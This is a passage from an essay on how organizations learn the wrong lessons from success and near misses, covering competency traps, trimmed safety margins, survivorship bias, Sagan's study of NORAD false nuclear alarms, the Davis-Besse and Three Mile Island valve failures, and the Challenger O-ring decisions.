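Once staff associate a routine with success, they use it more and try other routines less. Levitt and March argue that a consistently successful organization ends up committed to routines that depend more on its early, fairly arbitrary choices than on anything it learned. Practice strengthens the commitment. A crew that has used one shutdown procedure for years will carry it out faster than a better procedure it has tried twice, so even an honest comparison favors the old one. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. Being promoted for good results similarly leads managers to overestimate their control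 over the risks.

Disagreement inside organizations limits this somewhat. Levitt and March report that rival groups judge the same outcome differently and that new leaders judge past results less favorably than their predecessors did, so organizations tend to be less satisfied with their own performance than individuals are. But disagreement can also continue after a failure, since supporters of the failed policy tend to think the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough.

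A more direct remedy is to set a target that the organization often misses. If operators count every unexplained pressure reading as a failure, they may have 50 failures a year to learn from instead of none, and can see which routines reduce them. The preoccupation with failure that Weick and Sutcliffe describe can have this effect. The remedy works only if the readings are related to the disaster. Otherwise the staff may become very good at eliminating odd readings and wrongly believe they have made the plant safer.

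### Cutting the margin after each success

Success can also change the system itself. In *Challenger*, a paper on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) described a process they called fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and both try to learn from experience. Each success makes them more confident of the next, so a safety margin that once seemed necessary begins to look like waste. They trim it, the system succeeds again, and they trim it further. Each cut lowers the probability of success, and Starbuck and Milliken say the process continues until a serious failure.

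Suppose the load on a rocket part varies from launch to launch, following a bell curve with a mean of 100 tons and a standard deviation of 10 tons. Engineers first build the part to hold 150 tons. After every successful launch, they build the next part to hold one ton less, to save weight. The table compares the true risk with the estimate of an observer who starts from the uniform prior and knows only that every launch so far has succeeded.

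| Launch | Strength of part | True risk on this launch | Observer's estimate before launch | Chance of no failure through this launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 tons | 1 in 3.5 million | 50% | Over 99.99% |
| 11 | 140 tons | 1 in 32,000 | 8.3% | 99.99% |
| 21 | 130 tons | 1 in 740 | 4.5% | 99.5% |
| 31 | 120 tons | 1 in 44 | 3.1% | 91% |
| 41 | 110 tons | 1 in 6 | 2.4% | 38% |

The observer's estimate falls with every launch while the true risk rises. The estimate is much too high at first, but from the 33rd launch it is too low. By the 40th, the part is more likely than not to have failed. The observer calculates correctly but assumes that the system stays the same, while the engineers are weakening it because of the successes the observer is counting.

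An article published by NASA (2013) describes something similar in rocket engineering. Cross-checks and reviews made launch vehicles more reliable but more expensive, and pressure to reduce costs eventually led engineers and managers to cut back on safety measures. The article also cites the engineer Henry Petroski's argument that success encourages designers to reduce margins.

Trimming a margin can be reasonable. In the example, the first ten cuts leave the risk on a launch at 1 in 32,000, and a lighter part may be well worth that. The error comes from learning only whether the part held. If the engineers had put a gauge on it, after 20 or 30 launches they would have known the average load and roughly how much it varied, and could have set a minimum strength in advance. They would still have had to guess whether extreme loads follow the same bell curve as ordinary ones, and someone would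 have had to defend the minimum against people with a budget to meet. Rochlin lists, as one feature of a high-reliability organization, that it cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity. That would stop fine-tuning, but it leaves open who would enforce the limit when the savings are real and the danger is invisible.

### Dropping good options and keeping dangerous ones

Organizations also choose which experiences to have, because they stop using what disappoints them. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, and will not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered it as another explanation for caution and resistance to change, which people often attribute to personality or culture. Their simulated learners try options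 and tend to repeat whatever went well. They become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and new ones, because they stop collecting the evidence that would have corrected the bias.

Suppose a firm adopts a new inspection method that gives good results in 60 percent of months and bad results in 40 percent, and drops it for good as soon as the bad months outnumber the good ones. The firm has a 40 percent chance of dropping the method after the first month and a two-thirds chance of dropping it eventually (0.4 divided by 0.6). Most such firms would therefore reject a method that works more often than not, based on their own experience.

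Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to learners who use a disappointing option less often but don't abandon it. These learners keep using an option they overrate and so discover their mistake, but they gather less evidence about an option they underrate and may never learn that they were wrong.

Learners who reject risky options too readily will not necessarily have fewer accidents. The new and uncertain option may be a safety measure, like the inspection method, and an option whose only drawback is a rare disaster looks excellent on nearly every trial. Suppose skipping a check saves a firm $10,000 a month but carries a 1 in 200 chance each month of an accident costing $10 million. On average the practice costs five times what it saves. Yet a firm that adopts it has a 74 percent chance of going five years without an accident, and throughout that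 time its accounts will show a saving every month. By Denrell's argument, the firm will eventually discover its mistake because it keeps using the practice, but it will do so by having the accident.

Patience makes the first error less likely. If the firm with the new inspection method waits until bad months lead good ones by five, its chance of ever dropping the method falls from 67 percent to 13 percent. Levitt and March similarly argue that somewhat slow and imprecise learning often has an advantage. But patience also delays dropping a bad method. If the method gave good results in only 40 percent of months, the patient firm would take 25 months on average to drop it, compared with five for the hasty firm. Patience is therefore a poor rule for any practice that might cause a catastrophe during the wait.

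Other organizations' experience can help too. In *Vicarious Learning Without Knowledge Differentials*, Park and Puranam found in computer simulations that learners can benefit from one another even when none of them knows more at the start. They argue that this happens because vicarious learning corrects known weaknesses of learning by doing. For instance, a firm that gave up on a good method after one bad month may return to it after seeing a competitor succeed with it.

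### Learning from the organizations that are left

Organizations can learn usefully from competitors only if they can see the failures as well as the successes. Denrell (2003) pointed out in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that many organizations have been eliminated, so only the survivors can be observed, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of these. People who study them can therefore come to believe in practices that do nothing for performance, or harm it.

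Suppose 100 refineries skip their annual maintenance shutdown, each saving $5 million a year, while another 100 continue to shut down for maintenance. Over ten years, explosions destroy 20 of the refineries that skip maintenance, at a cost of $500 million each, and none of the others. A consultant then visits the 180 surviving refineries. None of them has had an explosion, and the 80 that skip maintenance have each saved $50 million, so the consultant could easily recommend skipping it. Including the 20 destroyed refineries reverses the conclusion, because the explosions cost $10 billion and the total savings are less than $5 billion.

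The way people describe firms can add to the bias. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell says that people call the same decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. He concedes that knowing about the missing failures is not enough to show what causes success, because the data are noisy and luck matters a great deal.

His argument probably applies less to large industrial accidents than to ordinary bankruptcies. A failed restaurant closes with little notice, but a refinery explosion usually leads to an official investigation whose report competitors can read. Near misses and abandoned projects are easier to overlook. Accident reports also have the opposite bias, because investigators study only cases that ended in disaster. If they find overdue repairs before every explosion, they still need to know how many refineries had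 overdue repairs and did not explode.

Pooling experience across an industry can also lead people to overestimate how much evidence they have. Levitt and March warn that this happens when organizations' experiences are not independent, and that part of what an organization learns from others may be its own earlier knowledge repeated back to it. If five airlines each trust a component because the other four do, they may all be relying on one set of tests.

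### Getting more out of one event

An organization that cannot risk more accidents can try to learn more from the few events it has. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, discuss two ways to do this. People can either examine an event in more detail and interpret it in several ways, or simulate experience they never had.

A single event, however closely people study it, is much better for suggesting explanations than for deciding between them. Suppose a pump fails at a chemical plant and its backup starts eight seconds late. An engineer blames a worn relay, the shift supervisor blames hurried maintenance, and a union representative blames the departure of two technicians. The late start fits all three explanations equally well. To decide between them, investigators need to look for worn relays elsewhere, check other hurried jobs, and see whether faults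 have increased since the technicians left. If they accept the engineer's explanation and end the investigation, they will replace a relay without making these checks.

Simulated experience includes what March and colleagues call hypothetical histories, accounts of events that could have happened but did not. Analysts take a near miss, change one circumstance, such as the weather or an operator's reaction time, and work out what would have followed. Levitt and March see a political advantage in this, because hypothetical accidents have no victims to compensate, and disputes over responsibility and legal liability make it harder to draw conclusions after a real disaster. However, the analysts may be wrong about what would have happened.

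March and colleagues recognize this problem in near misses. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, people can take it as evidence that collisions are a danger or that pilots are good at avoiding them. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study of one month's data from four airports with ground-tracking equipment. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times at John F. Kennedy International Airport, out of 148,883 interactions, and six times at Minneapolis–St. Paul. An airport manager could see safety in the Kennedy figures, because fewer than one interaction in 18,000 was close and all of them ended safely, while a safety officer could see danger, because eight a month is nearly 100 a year at one airport.

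Both would be right about the numbers, but interpreting them requires finding out why the aircraft did not collide. A safeguard worked if a pilot had seen the other aircraft and was already braking, whereas the crews were lucky if neither had noticed. The record can also show that some hypothetical histories are too pessimistic. If an analyst judges that one in 50 such encounters would normally end in a collision, an airport with eight encounters a month should have about two collisions a year. If it has gone ten years without one, the analyst is almost certainly wrong. By the rule of three, those 960 encounters put the upper limit on the collision rate at about 0.3 percent per encounter.

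Organizations also need their members to agree on what an event meant, or they will not act on it together. March and colleagues distinguish this agreement from interpreting the event correctly. Most members may believe a vivid but false story about a careless operator, while only one engineer believes the correct explanation. March and colleagues say that none of the methods they observed guarantees agreement, valid knowledge or even survival.

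Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009), in *Experiencing the Improbable*, distinguish two views of rare events that help to explain these disputes. A rare event can be seen as a data point for estimating a frequency, or as an occasion for people to make sense of what happened. A statistician who takes the first view will see little in a single near miss, and so risks missing an obvious cause. An investigator who takes the second may write a long report about it, but risks treating a coincidence as a cause. *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events* (2018), by Maslach, Branzei and colleagues, takes its title from this difficulty.

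Starbuck (2009), in *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, doubts that many people learn well from rare events. They see a rare event as full of peculiarities and outside interference, so they easily decide that it has no general lesson. Uncertainty also encourages wishful thinking and playing to audiences. Starbuck thinks people's existing beliefs matter most, since those who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn anything.

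The invented developer from the statistical argument shows how far a strong belief can resist evidence. After 150 clean releases, the confident observer put the risk of catastrophe at 0.087 percent per release. If the next release caused one, the same formula would raise the estimate only to 0.17 percent. A sensible person would then conclude that the original confidence was mistaken, but the calculation includes no step for questioning it. Starbuck still thinks that people and organizations can benefit significantly from actively trying to learn from rare events.

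### Whether high-reliability practices prevent these errors

The models show that intelligent people following reasonable rules can learn the wrong lesson, but not how often this happens. If every organization trimmed its safety margins until something broke, air traffic control would be much more dangerous than it is. Levitt and March say that organizations learn despite these problems, and that people should compare learning with its real alternatives, such as planning and bargaining, which also produce mistakes.

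High-reliability practices meet some of the conditions for avoiding these errors. Regular drills, for example, keep emergency procedures familiar without an emergency. Levitt and March report that organizations have trouble retrieving knowledge they have not used for a long time, and staff in a well-run plant use emergency procedures less than any others. Attention to near misses is less certain to help. *Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations* (2025) treats near misses as early warnings that do little harm, but staff can also find them reassuring.

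Levitt and March's advice on experiments is harder to follow. They argue that frequent small changes tend to produce random drift, because people alter the situation again before they have understood it. They recommend making fewer, larger changes, one at a time. Suppose a plant has about 20 incidents a year. If a change halves that number, a little over a year of records on each side of the change will usually show it. If a change prevents one incident in ten, the plant would need nearly 40 years of records on each side to distinguish the improvement from chance.

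This complicates Wildavsky's proposal that society sample the unknown in small doses. A small change may be safe to try, but operators will learn little from the plant's accident record about whether it helped. A large change would be more informative, but operators of a hazardous system are reluctant to attempt one in their core operations. They can avoid this dilemma if they can measure the effect of a small change directly, as with a gauge on a rocket part, or try a large change in a simulator.

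A simulator would also counter the hot stove effect, since crews could keep practicing an option after a bad result without harming anyone. It can let them experience the disaster that a risky shortcut has not yet caused. But its designers choose which failures to include and how the equipment will respond based on what the organization already believes, so the simulator is likely to miss the unforeseen combinations of failures that worried Perrow.

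## Near accidents with American nuclear weapons: Sagan's archival study

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan asked which theory of accidents better describes an organization whose worst failure would be an accidental nuclear war. He searched formerly classified American files for close calls that outsiders had never heard of.

Neither high-reliability theory nor normal accident theory predicts frequent nuclear disasters, so the absence of one did not show which was right. Sagan therefore looked for points on which the theories disagree about how an organization behaves between disasters. He took care to describe high-reliability theorists fairly. *High reliability organizations* quotes him as saying they believe that a well-designed organization can compensate for human weaknesses, not that people are perfectly rational.

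| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' priorities | Leaders who put safety first can make the organization safe | Safety always competes with other goals |
| Backups | Duplicate devices and channels make the whole more reliable than its parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take risks |
| Training | Constant practice keeps staff ready | Staff cannot practice for accidents nobody has imagined |
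| Learning | Staff learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | Staff avoid blame, misreport events and rewrite history |

Sagan chose the American nuclear forces because their record should have supported the optimists. Their commanders had overwhelming reasons to prevent an accident and could afford many backups, and their crews were disciplined and drilled constantly. If even these forces made dangerous mistakes and learned little from them, most other organizations would probably do worse.

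### The missile that was about to hit Tampa

When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, its warning radars faced north, toward the Soviet Union. The air force hurriedly turned a few radars south, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey. On October 26 the Moorestown crew detected a test missile launched from Florida. According to JFKCountercoup (2012), a blog that summarizes Sagan's account, the crew almost mistook it for an attack, and officials then postponed all such test launches for the rest of the crisis.

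Two days later, Moorestown operators told the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters that interprets warnings of attack, that a nuclear strike would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. No explosion occurred. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* explains that a simulation tape was playing just as a satellite appeared on the instruments. Later that day, operators reported an unidentified object over Georgia that turned out to be another satellite.

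Officials had learned only about test launches from the first scare. They had not asked more generally how a test could look like an attack, so they were unprepared for the tape two days later. No public inquiry followed. The false warnings of the crisis remained virtually unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false alarms.

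### A backup that could have caused a false alarm

On January 21, 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the American air base at Thule, in Greenland. Investigators traced the fire to foam cushions that a crew member had put too close to a heating vent. Six of the seven men aboard survived. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion.

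The Thule crash was the second such accident in two years. In January 1966 another B-52 had collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. The Pentagon then reduced the number of nuclear-armed bombers it kept in the air, but did not ground them all until after Thule. Weapons designers later developed explosives that are less likely to go off in a crash. This was ordinary trial and error, and it worked, but only after two accidents had contaminated land in two countries.

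Sagan gave the crash a chapter titled "Redundancy and Reliability" because the bomber was there as a safeguard against a false alarm. Thule had a radar for detecting missiles coming over the Arctic. If the base fell silent, commanders would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had broken, so they kept a B-52 circling nearby to check. But the B-52 brought hydrogen bombs close to the radar. If it had crashed into the radar and one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, NORAD would have lost contact with both the base and the bomber and detected a nuclear blast, much as it would at the start of a real attack.

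That was unlikely, since designers had tried to make sure that a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion, and none occurred at Thule. But the possibility shows how a backup can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. *Limits of safety*, the abstract of a conference paper on the same research, claims that in highly complex organizations extra safety devices often produce hidden "common-mode failures", in which one cause disables several safeguards together. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a reactor in Michigan where, in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

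These objections don't apply to every safety measure, because engineers can also remove a hazard instead of adding a backup. Dulac and colleagues count backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer, and prefer simpler designs with less dangerous contents. Keeping hydrogen bombs off airborne bombers removed a hazard in this way.

### NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980

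On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The warning appeared at NORAD, at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centers, and at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. Officers canceled the alert because the satellites and radars themselves showed no attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

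The National Security Archive reports that engineers had been testing software on NORAD's working computers, and the software's simulated attack had reached the real warning display in a way that nobody could reproduce. The Pentagon instead told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. In March 1980 NORAD's commander wrote that he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, but that "stringent safeguards have been established to preclude a repetition." Eleven weeks later NORAD's computers produced another false alert, and two more followed in the first week of June.

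Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the June alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, they recount that at 2:26 a.m. on June 3 a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. Within minutes, officers at every command post had decided that the warnings were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks.

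The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of formal alarm, to close the incident. But the conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on June 6, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

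NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD could not see the mistake because it had no display of what it was sending.

The repairs went well beyond the chip. NORAD changed the format of the message, added checks for transmission errors, and installed a display and an alarm to alert its own staff when a real warning went out. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. NORAD also got its separate test facility. Officials approved it in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and it began work in September 1980. These changes directly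 addressed the causes of both the 1979 and the 1980 alarms. People also seem to have learned from the November alarm, since no NORAD fighters took off in June.

But false warnings continued. Charles Bowsher, head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the system five years later and testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that NORAD had addressed the earlier causes but that "false events have not stopped." The air force had recognized in 1980 that NORAD's computers and those at the other posts could assess the same data differently, and about half of those differences remained. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987 and now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980, although they did not lead to alerts. NORAD and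 the other commands seem to have become better at stopping false warnings from spreading than at preventing them.

### Four obstacles to learning

Sagan identified four obstacles to learning from near accidents: ambiguous feedback, blame and self-protection, faulty reporting, and secrecy. The records of the NORAD alarms contain examples of each.

Investigators agreed on most of the facts but reached very different verdicts. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, and that the system had worked because people had caught the machine's error. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis." Bowsher later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." An alarm that ends safely can be taken as evidence that the system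 works or that it nearly caused a crisis.

Sagan complains that defense officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape to avoid admitting that the organization had failed. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as a cause. But some chip was bound to fail eventually, and the more serious mistake was to use a message in which one wrong digit looked like an attack. The Pentagon did acknowledge "faulty message design" and correct it, so Sagan's complaint applies better to how officials presented the failures than to the engineers' repairs.

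The officers who briefed Senator Hart after the November alarm were protecting NORAD as well. They told him they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, but the National Security Archive has since reported that NORAD concluded eight minutes into the alarm that an "attack was underway." The officers noted in their report on the briefing that they had avoided discussing how NORAD's computers were connected to the Pentagon's worldwide command system. GAO had been criticizing NORAD's use of that system's standard computers since 1978.

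Even the outside investigators worked in a political setting. Hart and Goldwater wanted to exempt the warning system from the government's slow rules for buying computers. GAO's report for Jack Brooks, the congressman the purchasing law was named after, found no evidence that those rules had caused the failures. GAO may well have been right, but the alarms had become evidence in a dispute about procurement.

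Reporting was poor even inside the organization. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false warnings caused by its own equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year, so its managers could hardly have known whether the problem was getting worse. Official accounts also contained errors. The State Department told NATO allies that fighters had taken off in November because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that no such alert had happened. GAO listed June 6 among the threat assessment conferences, although the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that staff had stopped the alarm before it reached that level.

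Secrecy made these errors harder to correct and kept units from learning about one another's mistakes. A simulated attack was mistaken for a real one at Moorestown in 1962 and again at NORAD in 1979. Almost nobody knew about the first case, so engineers testing software in 1979 had little chance of learning from it. The public did not learn of the false alert of May 28, 1980, until 2012. *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (Unredacted, 2012) shows that in 2012 the Pentagon was still withholding parts of its memoranda about the alarms. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because details of how a warning system fails could help an enemy defeat it. But that reason applies most strongly to the serious weaknesses that other units most need to know about.

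### The exchange of 1994

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on Sagan's book in 1994. La Porte and Rochlin, answering as the "strawman" of his argument, objected that he had presented two compatible lines of research as opposites. They said the Berkeley group had described how some organizations achieved unusually good records, and had not promised that every organization could do so or that accidents would never happen. They also pointed out that there had been no accidental detonation of an American nuclear weapon and no accidental war, as one would expect of a highly reliable organization.

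In a passage that Sagan's publisher quotes, Perrow praised the book for bringing the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity." Sagan had extended Perrow's account of technical systems to include the interests of the people who run them. Those interests help explain why an organization might fail to correct even a fault it understands.

Sagan replied in *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability* that the theories do disagree on testable questions, including whether backups help and whether organizations learn from close calls. He also argued that researchers should study power and conflicting interests more, since safety depends partly on who pays for it and who takes the blame.

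La Porte and Rochlin had a point about the scope of their research. Dulac and colleagues quote La Porte and Consolini's description of organizations that make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations." NORAD, which could not see its own outgoing messages, does not fit that description. But a theory that covers only organizations with almost complete understanding of their technology offers little reassurance about the others. And if researchers exclude an organization once its close calls come to light, no close call can count against the theory.

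Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a reply to one of his later comments, reports his view that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices. If so, a long period without an accident does not disprove the theory, because the accident may not have happened yet. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, observes that the core arguments in such debates have stayed remarkably stable over the years and that issues remain unresolved.

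### What the absence of nuclear war proves

No accidental nuclear war occurred in the 44 years between the first Soviet atomic test and Sagan's book. By the rule of three, that record rules out only risks above about 7 percent a year. La Porte and Rochlin were right that this record is consistent with great reliability, but it is also consistent with a risk no government would knowingly accept.

Roberts once proposed a more generous test, which Dulac and colleagues criticize. She counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Researchers can make this number almost as large as they like by choosing what counts as a chance to fail. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,850 missile display conferences, the lowest level of formal alarm, mostly about harmless events. If each was a chance for war,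 the upper limit on the rate of war is about one per 1,300 conferences. But, as with any count of near misses, this adds nothing to the record of 18 months without a war, from which the upper limit is two wars a year.

In both 1979 and 1980, officers stopped the alarm by checking NORAD's warning against satellites and radars that the fault had not affected. This is good evidence that the sensors protected against errors in NORAD's computers, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if the sensors had also detected something. Sagan argues that a false alert could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, and one of them seemed at first to be on a course that could reach the United States. The chip that caused the 1980 false warning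 failed 11 weeks later. If the two events had coincided, which was unlikely on any given night, officers would have lost their best reason for dismissing the warning.

Sagan's archival evidence shows that such paths existed and that an organization with every reason to learn often learned too narrowly. This refutes the claim that good intentions, money and discipline guarantee learning. The evidence doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe was, because Sagan looked for close calls and had no comparable record of the faults that staff noticed and fixed. One organization's history also can't show how common such failures of learning are elsewhere.

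American files also could not settle the question of accidental war, because it depended partly on Soviet decisions. The Strategic Air Command could have handled every false alarm correctly and still have frightened the Soviet Union into a mistake. After the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own, starting a chain reaction. A Pentagon official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

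If organizations learn as poorly from close calls as Sagan believes, governments would do better to give officers more time to recognize false alarms than to rely on preventing them all. In *On the Brink*, a 2013 book review, Sagan argued that no policy goal requires keeping more than a thousand nuclear weapons on a hair trigger. But Hart and Goldwater had defended the order to start the bombers' engines as prudent, because missiles from nearby submarines might have left the crews only a few minutes to escape.

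## Accidents that followed earlier warnings: Three Mile Island, the space shuttles and the Boeing 737 MAX

Sagan's close calls ended safely, so people could still disagree about how dangerous they had been. After a reactor is wrecked or a plane crashes, the danger is beyond dispute, and official investigators can collect memos, test results and testimony from before the accident. In the cases below, someone had seen an earlier sign of the same failure. The organizations failed to act for different reasons, so a remedy for one case may not help in another.

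### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

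Emergency pumps started automatically. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the pumps would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve open. But the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and worried that the plant was filling with water. The open valve was at the top of that tank, so the level there could stay high while the core ran short of water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

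Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had made nearly the same mistake 18 months earlier, in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell. The operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. They were luckier than the operators at Three Mile Island because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and someone shut off the leak with a second valve after about 20 minutes.

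Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated, and several people understood what the incident meant. As the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recounts, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, analyzed the problem independently and sent his work to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety. All of this happened more than a year before the accident, but nobody told the other utilities what their operators should do.

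The Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written what March and colleagues call a hypothetical history, and he was right. The people who studied the incident drew the correct lesson, but it didn't reach the operators who needed it. A senior engineer's request for more precise instructions got lost inside the company. Relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either.

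The NRC also had a reason, though a bad one, to pay little attention. Its licensing reviews concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, and a valve stuck open amounts to a small one. A 1974 government study had found that small breaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. The commission said that, on the study's figures, the United States should already have expected an accident like Three Mile Island in the 400 or so reactor-years its plants had run. The regulator's own risk model therefore included this path to an accident, but the NRC had not used the model systematically in its reviews.

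At least three people had foreseen the main elements of this combination of failures, which counts against Perrow's view that nobody could have. But his description fits the operators' situation well. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. One of the plant's operators had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility had changed nothing.

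### How engineers came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, because a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters failed. All seven crew members were killed. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping, with the second as a backup for the first. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had been finding damaged O-rings for years.

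The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had kept launching despite this damage, and that Thiokol engineers had objected to the launch the night before. The press concluded that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to think this was wrong after going through the engineering records in the National Archives and interviewing many of the people involved. *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) summarizes her explanation, which she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept anomalies as normal because none has yet led to disaster.

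At first, the engineers expected no O-ring damage at all. When they found some after a flight in 1981, they analyzed it, judged it acceptable and thought they had fixed the cause. The O-rings came back undamaged from the next flight, which seemed to confirm their judgment. When damage appeared again, they already had a precedent for accepting it. Tests showed that if the first ring failed, the second would hold, so they officially classified the joint as an "Acceptable Risk." Over the following years, they ran increasingly sophisticated tests that supported this belief, and accepted more and more damage.

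NASA's review process then strengthened the belief. Before each launch, the risk assessment passed through four levels of review, where people from different specialties were invited to challenge it. Vaughan reports that about 150 people took part at one level. But whenever reviewers found a problem, engineers fixed it before the next level met, so the original assessment moved up with more evidence behind it. By 1986 the whole organization trusted the backup ring. Both rings were in the same joint and exposed to the same cold, the kind of shared weakness that Sagan warned about in backups.

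No one ever decided to accept a large risk. According to Vaughan, each decision seemed correct and routine to the engineers who made it, and the direction of the decisions was visible only in retrospect. This differs from the fine-tuning that Starbuck and Milliken describe, in which people deliberately trim a safety margin. The shuttle engineers changed their standard for judging the joint while its basic design stayed the same.

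Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which rules out only risks above about 12 percent per flight. The damaged O-rings were far more informative, but engineers had come to treat them as evidence that the joint could tolerate damage.

NASA could not have flown the shuttle without accepting some anomalies, because it was an experimental vehicle and engineers expected anomalies in every part of it. They learned most about how it behaved by inspecting the parts that came back. Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that the theory of normalization of deviance has significant limitations as a basis for assessing and managing risk. One obvious limitation is that the theory describes how people come to accept a dangerous anomaly, but not how to tell it from harmless ones. The engineers might have done better to write down in 1981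 how much damage would make them stop flying. They could still have changed the limit later, but they would have been aware that they were changing it.

The night before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted colder weather than at any previous launch, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F. The coldest launch so far had been at that temperature and had the worst O-ring damage. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted the limit they proposed. In a teleconference among 34 people at three sites, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the analysis. The managers would have had to defend it to their superiors, and the new limit would have delayed many later launches.

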